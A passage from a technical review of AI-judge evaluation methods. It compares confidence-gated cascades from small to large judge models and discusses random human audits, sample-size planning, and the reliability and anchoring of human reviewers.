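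The cascade was cheap compared with GPT-6, but it cost 61 times as much as JEV alone for an uncertain gain of 0.8 points. Its more plausible benefit was that it accepted fewer unsupported claims than JEV. The cascade accepted 19.2% of them, compared with 23.2% for JEV and 14.1% for GPT-6. A stricter threshold that escalated 65% of claims lowered the cascade's rate to 13.6% at a cost of $6.43, though the researchers found that threshold on the test data. If accepting an unsupported claim is the more serious error, the evaluator could apply a stricter threshold to "supported" verdicts than to "unsupported" ones, though the study didn't test this.

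Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a product that includes claim verification. They released their predictions and code.

### Confidence that can't go any lower

Burleigh, at Khan Academy, studied AI judges that decided whether a student had shown a particular kind of understanding in a written conversation with an AI about a mathematics problem. Burleigh asked three small models for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then replayed cascades to larger models from the same companies. The table reports agreement with the majority of three experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

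| Cascade | AUROC | Small model | Cascade | Large model | Escalated | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Pro | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | 81% |

The remaining gap to the large model was small enough to be due to chance for the Claude and GPT cascades, but not for the Gemini cascade, where Burleigh blames poor confidence estimates. The Gemini gate was still quite selective, closing 61% of the gap between its two models by escalating 13% of decisions. The Claude gate closed 53% by escalating 7%.

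The Gemini model's real problem seems to be that it used only three confidence values. Even at 0.99, the strictest threshold Burleigh tried, the gate accepted 87% of its verdicts, and there was no practical way to escalate a few more. This is hard to see from an AUROC. Before choosing a first-stage judge, an evaluator should check both how well its confidence values separate right from wrong verdicts and how many escalation rates they allow.

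### Routing on unfamiliar pairs

A low confidence can mean that people themselves would be divided, or that the judge hasn't seen anything similar. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried to escalate only for the second reason. Their first stage was a small model trained on human preferences to compare two answers, and their fallback was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They measured unfamiliarity as

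u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where φ represents the pair as a list of numbers, Σ is small in directions that the training data cover well, and λ sets the scale. For a pair similar to the training data, u is close to 1. Two evenly matched but familiar answers therefore don't trigger escalation.

On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 by this measure raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%, while choosing the same number of pairs at random raised it to 88.2%. The unfamiliar pairs took longer to judge, so random routing could send 42.5% of pairs in about the same total time, 540 seconds, but it reached only 89.1% accuracy.

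The researchers also used the cascade while training a language model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, the cascade compared them, and training rewarded the preferred ones. This was a stronger live test because each verdict affected the answers the cascade compared later. When about 18% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing. These differences are small, and on MT-Bench one of the random-routing runs tied for the best score.

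### Escalating the likely winners

*PEAR* uses a confidence gate in the opposite way. An AI agent proposes changes to a shopping site's search system, and each change has to pass tests that use increasing amounts of resources. The four possible stages are a replay of old requests, a test on copies of current requests whose results users don't see, a short live trial and a longer live trial. At every stage, the gate calculates a confidence interval for the improvement. A change advances if the whole interval is above zero and is dropped if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the change stays at the same stage for more testing.

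This suits an evaluator who wants to find a winner and doesn't need to rank the rest, but candidates can advance by luck. The reported experiments skipped the replay stage, and 13 candidates advanced from 454 trials on copied requests. If the gate used 95% intervals, about 11 trials would pass by chance even if none of the changes had any effect.

The live trials were therefore essential. In one task, candidates from the first two phases of the search showed no significant improvement in the longer trial, and the third phase produced one that raised orders per active user by 3.3%. In another task, a candidate with an estimated gain of 46% on copied requests gained 2.7% in the longer trial, while one with an estimated gain of 62% gained 2.2%. The estimates came from a model's predictions and the trial results from actual orders, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the change in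 ranking is a warning against choosing candidates by the estimates alone. The company also requires a person to approve every change before users see it.

### Why the results differ

Comparing each gate with random escalation makes the studies easier to reconcile.

| Study and data | First stage | Fallback | Escalated | Confidence gate | Random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RewardBench | 92.8% | 92.4% | 25% | 93.7% | 92.7% |
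| Li and colleagues, JudgeBench | 81.3% | 93.0% | 65% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Li and colleagues, PPE, live | 78.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| Do Rosario and Atef, claims | 73.3% | 73.8% | 30% | 74.1% | 73.4% |
| Nandakishore, RewardBench | 54.9% | 86.8% | 93% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, RM-Bench | 68.0% | 88.1% | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

*Accuracy of each judge alone and of each cascade. The random figures in the first three rows are calculated from the two judges' accuracies, assuming the same escalation rate.*

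The gate added most, 3 to 5 points, where the fallback was at least ten points better than the first stage and the first stage was still clearly better than chance. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly tested smaller differences. JEV was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of their 27 main comparisons, so escalating to a language model often could not improve accuracy much.

A fallback's strength depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-6 was the fallback for both JudgeBench and the claims, but was far ahead of JEV only on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues found that JEV keeps up when the evidence for a verdict is visible in the text but falls behind when the judge has to work something out. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 27.6 points on logic puzzles, 14.3 on mathematics and 12.9 on code.

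Extra reasoning may be less useful for rating scales, where a judge also has to know how strict the raters were. On ELLIPSE, human raters put 36.3% of cases in the top two levels, while JEV and the three cheaper language models put at most 4.2% there. A fallback model that misjudges the raters' strictness in the same way can't correct the error. JEV's confidence was also less informative on the rating scales, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.70 on those seven sets, compared with 0.88 on RewardBench.

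Wrong labels can make errors look more correlated than they are, because two judges that both answer correctly are both counted as wrong. In Li and colleagues' check of 240 judgments about whether evidence supported an answer, JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 26, and human reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of those. On JudgeBench, the reviewers sided with the judges on 1 of 15 such cases and found no clear answer on 10. In the claim-verification study, the judges shared 66 errors, when about 22 would be expected if they erred independently. Without a similar check, it isn't clear how many of the 66 were the judges' mistakes.

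The studies compare their cascades with different baselines. Li and colleagues mainly compare theirs with GPT-6, the fallback, while Rao and Callison-Burch use the best single judge available. On the 4,850 judgments, the best single judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 91.1% at half of GPT-6's fee. The cascade from JEV to GPT-6 scored 0.9 points lower. A cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.2%, only 0.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol alone, but cost about a third as much.

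## Human review of the uncertain cases

A human reviewer can correct a mistake that every AI judge makes, but only if the pair is sent to them. Reviewers have three jobs in a gated evaluation. They settle pairs that the AI judges couldn't, check a sample of the verdicts that the gate accepted, and label the pairs that the evaluator uses to set thresholds.

Which pairs to send to human reviewers depends on how the labels will be used. To settle uncertain pairs, the evaluator should choose those where a human verdict is most likely to improve the ranking. To check the judge's accepted verdicts, the evaluator needs a random sample of them, including the most confident ones. Setting a threshold requires labels on both sides of it. Labels on escalated pairs can show that the threshold is too strict, because they reveal how often the judge would have been right anyway, but the evaluator needs labels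 on accepted pairs to find out whether it is too lenient.

### What reviewers miss if they see only uncertain pairs

Suppose an AI judge compares 1,000 pairs. The gate accepts 800 verdicts, of which 760 are right, and sends the other 200, of which 120 are right, to human reviewers. The judge's accuracy is therefore 88%. Reviewers who never err would correct 80 mistakes and raise the final accuracy to 96%. The remaining 40 mistakes are all among the accepted verdicts, which nobody reviews.

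These reviews also misrepresent the judge's overall accuracy. The judge was right on only 60% of the reviewed pairs. Assuming that every accepted verdict was right raises the estimate to 92%, which is too high. Reviewing more escalated pairs doesn't help, because they all come from the same unusual group.

A second AI judge is a poor substitute for human checks on the accepted verdicts, because AI judges often make the same confident errors. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. They agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses, but on a sample that three people also labelled, they agreed with the human majority on only 90.8% and 91.5%.

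### Random audits and weights

The remedy is to send people a random sample of the accepted verdicts too. If the evaluator audits 10% of the 800 accepted verdicts in the example, the 80 audited verdicts would contain four errors on average. Because each accepted verdict had a one in ten chance of selection, those four errors give an estimate of 40 among all 800. Adding the 80 errors among the escalated pairs gives 120 errors in 1,000, or 88% accuracy.

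This method is inverse-probability weighting, which HyPAC also applies to its calibration labels.

| Estimate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Escalated pairs only | 60% |
| All 280 reviewed pairs, unweighted | 70% |
| Escalated pairs, assuming accepted verdicts are right | 92% |
| All 280 reviewed pairs, weighted | 88% |

*Average estimates for a judge whose true accuracy is 88%.*

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it still varies by chance. Its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points with 80 audits. If there were only eight, each error found would count as 100, and the standard error would be about 6 points.

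The evaluator can audit some accepted verdicts more often than others, such as those just above the threshold. But the evaluator has to give every accepted verdict some chance of review and record that chance. If nobody reviews verdicts with a confidence above 0.99, weighting can't correct for the errors among them.

Because the correction comes from random selection, it works even if the judges are bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with two simulated failures. In one, the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in the other, all the judges failed together on the same 8% of cases. The confidence intervals remained valid in both tests, and they were designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checked the results. If the judges are worse than expected, the evaluator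 needs more audits to get a precise answer, but the answer doesn't become biased.

### Choosing the best system with few audits

Biased estimates do the most harm when an evaluator uses them to choose between systems. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to find the best of several configurations of a service, such as combinations of a chatbot and a prompt. An AI judge scores every case, and people review some.

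They prove that AI scores alone can't always identify the best configuration. Suppose the judge scores each of two configurations 0 on half its cases and 1 on the other half. In the first configuration, the cases scored 0 have a true quality of 0.2 and those scored 1 have a true quality of 1.0, for an average of 0.6. In the second, the true qualities are 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. Both configurations get the same mix of scores, so collecting more scores from the judge can't show which is better.

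Their estimator starts from the judge's average score and corrects it with the audits:

quality = average of F + average of (A/π)(Y − F)

F is the judge's score, Y is the human score, π is the probability of review, and A is 1 if a person reviews the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge scores an answer 0.9, a person would score it 0.5, and the probability of review is 25%. Without a review, the answer counts as 0.9. With a review, it counts as 0.9 + (0.5 − 0.9)/0.25, or −0.7. Over many such answers, the average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × (−0.7), or 0.5, which is the human score.

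The same group introduced their selection method, PP-LUCB, in a January 2026 paper, where they tested it only in simulation. In each round, the method evaluates the configuration with the highest estimate and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.

The audit rule sets the probability of review in proportion to √E[(Y − F)²], the typical size of the judge's error on similar cases. A fixed minimum keeps the probability above zero. For example, suppose the cases split evenly into two groups, with average squared errors of 0.25 and 0.05. With an average audit rate of 10%, people would review 13.8% of the first group and 6.2% of the second, a ratio of √5, or about 2.24.

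In simulations with four configurations and a gap of 0.1 between the best two, this rule had an average total cost of 809 units, compared with 1,552 for auditing all cases at the same rate. An AI judgment cost 1 unit and an audit cost 20.

### The 40 correct selections

The March 2026 version of the paper tests PP-LUCB on sorting customer support tickets into five priority levels. PP-LUCB had to choose the best of three configurations, which paired different language models with different prompts. It did so in all 40 trials, with people reviewing 10% of cases. The reported 90% saving in audit costs is relative to reviewing every case.

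This was an easy test for human review. All three configurations had an accuracy of about 0.85, but subtracting a penalty for long responses gave them final scores of 0.852, 0.682 and 0.284. A program can measure response length, so the audits mostly supplied information that didn't require a person.

The trials also don't show that the stopping rule works. The average audit rate was 10%, so the minimum rate can't be higher. Even if one configuration had received all 200 evaluations allowed in a trial, the paper's formula would give its quality a margin of error of about 3.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is too wide to separate the leader from its rivals. Either the configuration with the highest estimate was chosen when the evaluations ran out, or the trials used narrower intervals than the published ones. In a November revision, Ao and colleagues report that none of 1,000 PP-LUCB runs on four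 configurations had stopped after 2,000 rounds.

PP-LUCB did worse when the candidates were closer. With six language models on MT-Bench, it picked the best in 32% of 40 trials, compared with 17% for guessing. In another test, two of six service configurations tied for best, only 0.015 ahead of the next pair. PP-LUCB picked one of the top two in 75% of trials with about 6% of cases audited, and in 85% with about 50% audited. It used all 500 allowed evaluations in every trial. Roughly eight times as many audits raised the success rate by only 10 percentage points, which is discouraging for an evaluator whose leading candidates are nearly equal.

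### One label for several candidates

The November revision adds an idea that saves much more labeling. If one human label can check every candidate's answer to a question, the evaluator should collect that label only once, and only if the answers differ.

Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 customer queries to a bank, using four configurations to identify what each customer wanted. All four gave the same answer on 338 queries, which therefore can't show which configuration is better, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Finding a configuration within 1 percentage point of the best took 222 labels on average with random sampling, 28 when sampling only the 47 queries where the answers differed, and 24 with an adaptive method. Sampling only the disagreements reduced the total cost, including the cost of generating the answers, by 82%.

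Labelling only the disagreements would be a mistake when measuring quality, because it misses queries that all four configurations get wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether the winner is good enough still has to audit some unanimous cases. The reduction in labelling also depends on having a label that applies to every answer. An evaluator can't tell from a human preference between answers A and B whether either is better than C.

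### How many human ratings a study needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning the number of reviews in advance. An AI judge rates all N items, and people rate a random sample of n. The estimator corrects the judge's ratings with weighted human ones, as in PP-LUCB. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Here n* is the number of human ratings the study would need without an AI judge. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain.

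Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about 7 points. If R² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision.

| R² | Judge rates 400 items | Judge rates 2,000 items | Unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

*Human ratings needed to match the precision of 200 without an AI judge.*

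More AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below n*(1 − R²), so a weak judge saves few human ratings, however cheap it is. In the best-of-N study, GPT-5's separate scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. A judge with that correlation to human ratings would have an R² of 0.22, close to the value in the top row.

The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings give only as much precision as about 126 would on their own.

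Kim also considers reviewing some kinds of items more often than others. Suppose R² is 0.8 on 500 items and 0.3 on another 500. The best plan is for people to rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, a single rate for both groups would require about 101 ratings. Across the cases Kim examined, using separate rates reduced the number of ratings by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the groups had R² values of 0.6 and 0.3. A simple random audit is therefore a reasonable default unless the judge is much worse on one known kind of item.

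Kim's formula is for averages, such as how often one system beats another. An evaluator can use it to plan the audit of accepted verdicts, but not to determine which of two close candidates should rank higher.

### Learning where the judge can be trusted

*AURA* uses human labels to measure the judge's errors and to try to predict them on pairs that nobody has reviewed. It reverses verdicts that it predicts people would reject.

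A language model trained on preferences first turns each pair into a list of numbers that represents the difference between the judge's winner and loser. A small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a person would agree with the judge. The network learns from the human-labelled pairs and from its own more confident estimates. AURA then raises each estimate if people confirmed the judge's verdicts on similar pairs, and lowers it if they rejected them.

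Next, AURA chooses pairs for people to label. It favours pairs that have an estimate near 50%, would influence the network strongly, differ from those already labelled, or are close to trusted examples. The labels go back into the network, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. AURA then reverses any verdict whose estimated chance of human agreement is below 50%.

The researchers compared AURA with standard classifiers that used the same numerical representation and had human labels for 3%, 20% or 80% of the pairs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was one of the better ones.

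| Judge and data | Judge alone | Forest, 3% | Forest, 20% | Forest, 80% | AURA, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coding | 63.9% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, MT-Bench | 77.8% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 53.7% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 77.7% |

*Agreement with human preferences after corrections, by share of pairs with human labels.*

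More labels helped the random forest a little on the coding pairs, but with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it needed labels on 80% of the pairs just to match the judge alone. AURA's share of labeled pairs stayed near 3%, so these experiments don't show how its accuracy would change with more labels.

With GPT-5.4, AURA's gain of 3.3 points is 97 of 2,949 pairs, from about 101 human labels. Labelling 101 random pairs would have corrected about 36 errors directly, so spreading the evidence from the labels to similar pairs seems to have helped. The Qwen2.5-7B result is much harder to believe. AURA corrected a net total of about 2,100 verdicts from 279 labels, while the random forest reached only 60.3% with 7,107 labels and the same representation. I would want to see the Qwen2.5-7B result repeated on new data before relying on it.

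Choosing pairs carefully for review improved accuracy only slightly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy was 66.9% when AURA chose the pairs and 66.4% when it chose them at random, a difference of about 15 pairs in 2,820. With an untrained network, random choice gave higher accuracy. Removing the step that spreads evidence between similar pairs cut accuracy to 53.4%, ten percentage points below the judge alone.

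That makes AURA risky as an automatic corrector. In simulations, it also made the judge worse when the representation had many dimensions and didn't clearly separate good verdicts from bad ones. It would be safer to send the verdicts AURA flags as unreliable to a person instead of reversing them, and to keep auditing a random sample of the rest.

### When the judge doesn't know and when people disagree

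A human label is much more useful when the judge lacks information about what people prefer than when people are evenly divided. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the judge's lack of information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among people.

Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels, then adds the real labels. Suppose a prediction is worth five labels, and the judge expects an even split between A and B on two pairs. Nobody has labelled the first pair. Ten people have labelled the second, and they split five to five. The combined estimate is 50% for both pairs, so a gate based on overall uncertainty would treat them alike. But Lail's formula for the value of one more label is

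(1 − Σm²) / (t + 1)²

where m is the estimated share of people who would choose each answer and t is the total number of labels, real and assumed. This gives 0.5/36 for the first pair and 0.5/256 for the second, so a label on the first pair is worth about seven times as much.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how often each side would come up. The estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. The judge's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 15 when it gave enough for almost perfect predictions.

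The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each method chose 10% of the pairs for another label.

| How the method chose items | Prediction error removed |
|---|---|
| Judge's ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Overall uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Low stated confidence | 8.1 |

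Choosing items by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by overall uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did almost as well as choosing by ignorance. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so Lail's method chose largely by the number of labels. The 83% also comes from an exploratory comparison. Lail's planned main comparison showed a smaller gain of 4.5 units of error, with an interval that included zero.

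In a new ranking, no pair has human labels, so label counts can't help choose the first pairs for review. The method would then depend on detecting which pairs are unfamiliar to the judge, which the ChaosNLI data couldn't test. Label counts become useful once reviews come in. If several people have already split evenly on a pair, the next review should usually go to a different pair.

### How reliable the reviewers are

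People agree well on ordinary cases but less well on the kinds of cases that get escalated. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801 between human annotators on 1,994 items. In *SciIntBench*, three people independently labeled 1,000 responses to requests framed in five ways. Agreement was lowest on the covert requests, both among the people and between them and the AI judges. Jung and colleagues saw the same pattern on the pairs where their cascade abstained.

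An evaluator should measure reviewers' consistency on escalated pairs rather than on a general sample. One way is to give some of these pairs to two reviewers and count how often they agree. Another is to show a reviewer the same pair again later with the candidates in the opposite order. Frequent disagreement shows that a single verdict is unreliable, though agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right.

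Adding reviewers improves accuracy only modestly on hard pairs. If each reviewer is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. Asking the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same result with an average of 2.42 reviews per pair. At $1 a review, this costs $1.42 more per pair than a single review and prevents 0.084 errors per pair, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $17. The gain is smaller if the reviewers share a preference, such as for longer answers.

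Reviewers also need to be able to call a tie. If they have to choose between equally good answers, an arbitrary choice will look like a real preference. The reply form should offer at least four options: A is better, B is better, there is no meaningful difference, and I can't judge. A tie is a finding about the candidates, while "I can't judge" means the pair needs a specialist. When Li and colleagues checked RewardBench labels, they found seven pairs with no clear winner, which a forced choice would have hidden.

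AURA's experiments excluded ties, so its accuracy figures don't cover pairs in which people see no difference. Such pairs may be common in the last stage of a gated evaluation.

### Blind review

A reviewer who sees the AI judge's verdict first may lean towards it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose reviewers working alone are right on 75% of escalated pairs, and the AI judge is right on 55%. If reviewers who see the verdict simply adopt it on 40% of pairs, their accuracy falls to 67% (0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 55%).

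Anchoring can do more damage in an audit, because it hides the errors the audit is supposed to find. If 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong and anchored reviewers approve 40% of the wrong ones, the audit will report an error rate of 6%. Larger samples will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Inverse-probability weights don't help either, because they correct for how pairs were selected for review, not for mistakes in the reviews.

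Some evidence suggests that AI verdicts can change people's minds. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the researchers showed GPT-4's judgment to people who had already made a different choice. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. This wasn't a controlled test of anchoring, and some of the people willing to change may have been correcting real mistakes.

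The AURA experiments, the ChaosNLI test and the MT-Bench test of PP-LUCB can't show how much anchoring matters. All three reused human labels from existing datasets, so no reviewer had seen the verdict under test. Live reviewers who see the verdicts could be less accurate than assumed in these experiments.

In a blind review, the evaluator avoids biasing reviewers by hiding the AI judge's verdict, its confidence and the candidates' positions in the list, and by showing the two candidates in random order. Mixing escalated pairs with random audits in one queue also helps, because reviewers who see only uncertain pairs may come to expect close calls and report too many ties.

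A reviewer who can't see the judge's reasoning may miss a bug or false statement that it mentions. To avoid this and still get an independent verdict, the evaluator can record a blind verdict from the reviewer, then show the reasoning and record a second one. The evaluator should use the blind verdicts to estimate the judge's error rate and set thresholds. The second verdict can settle the pair if the reviewer identifies a specific fact that changed their mind.

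An evaluator can also measure anchoring by showing reviewers the AI judge's verdict on a random half of the pairs and hiding it on the rest. If reviewers agree with the judge more often when they can see its verdict, the verdict is influencing them. Including some pairs with known answers shows whether that influence makes reviewers more or less accurate.
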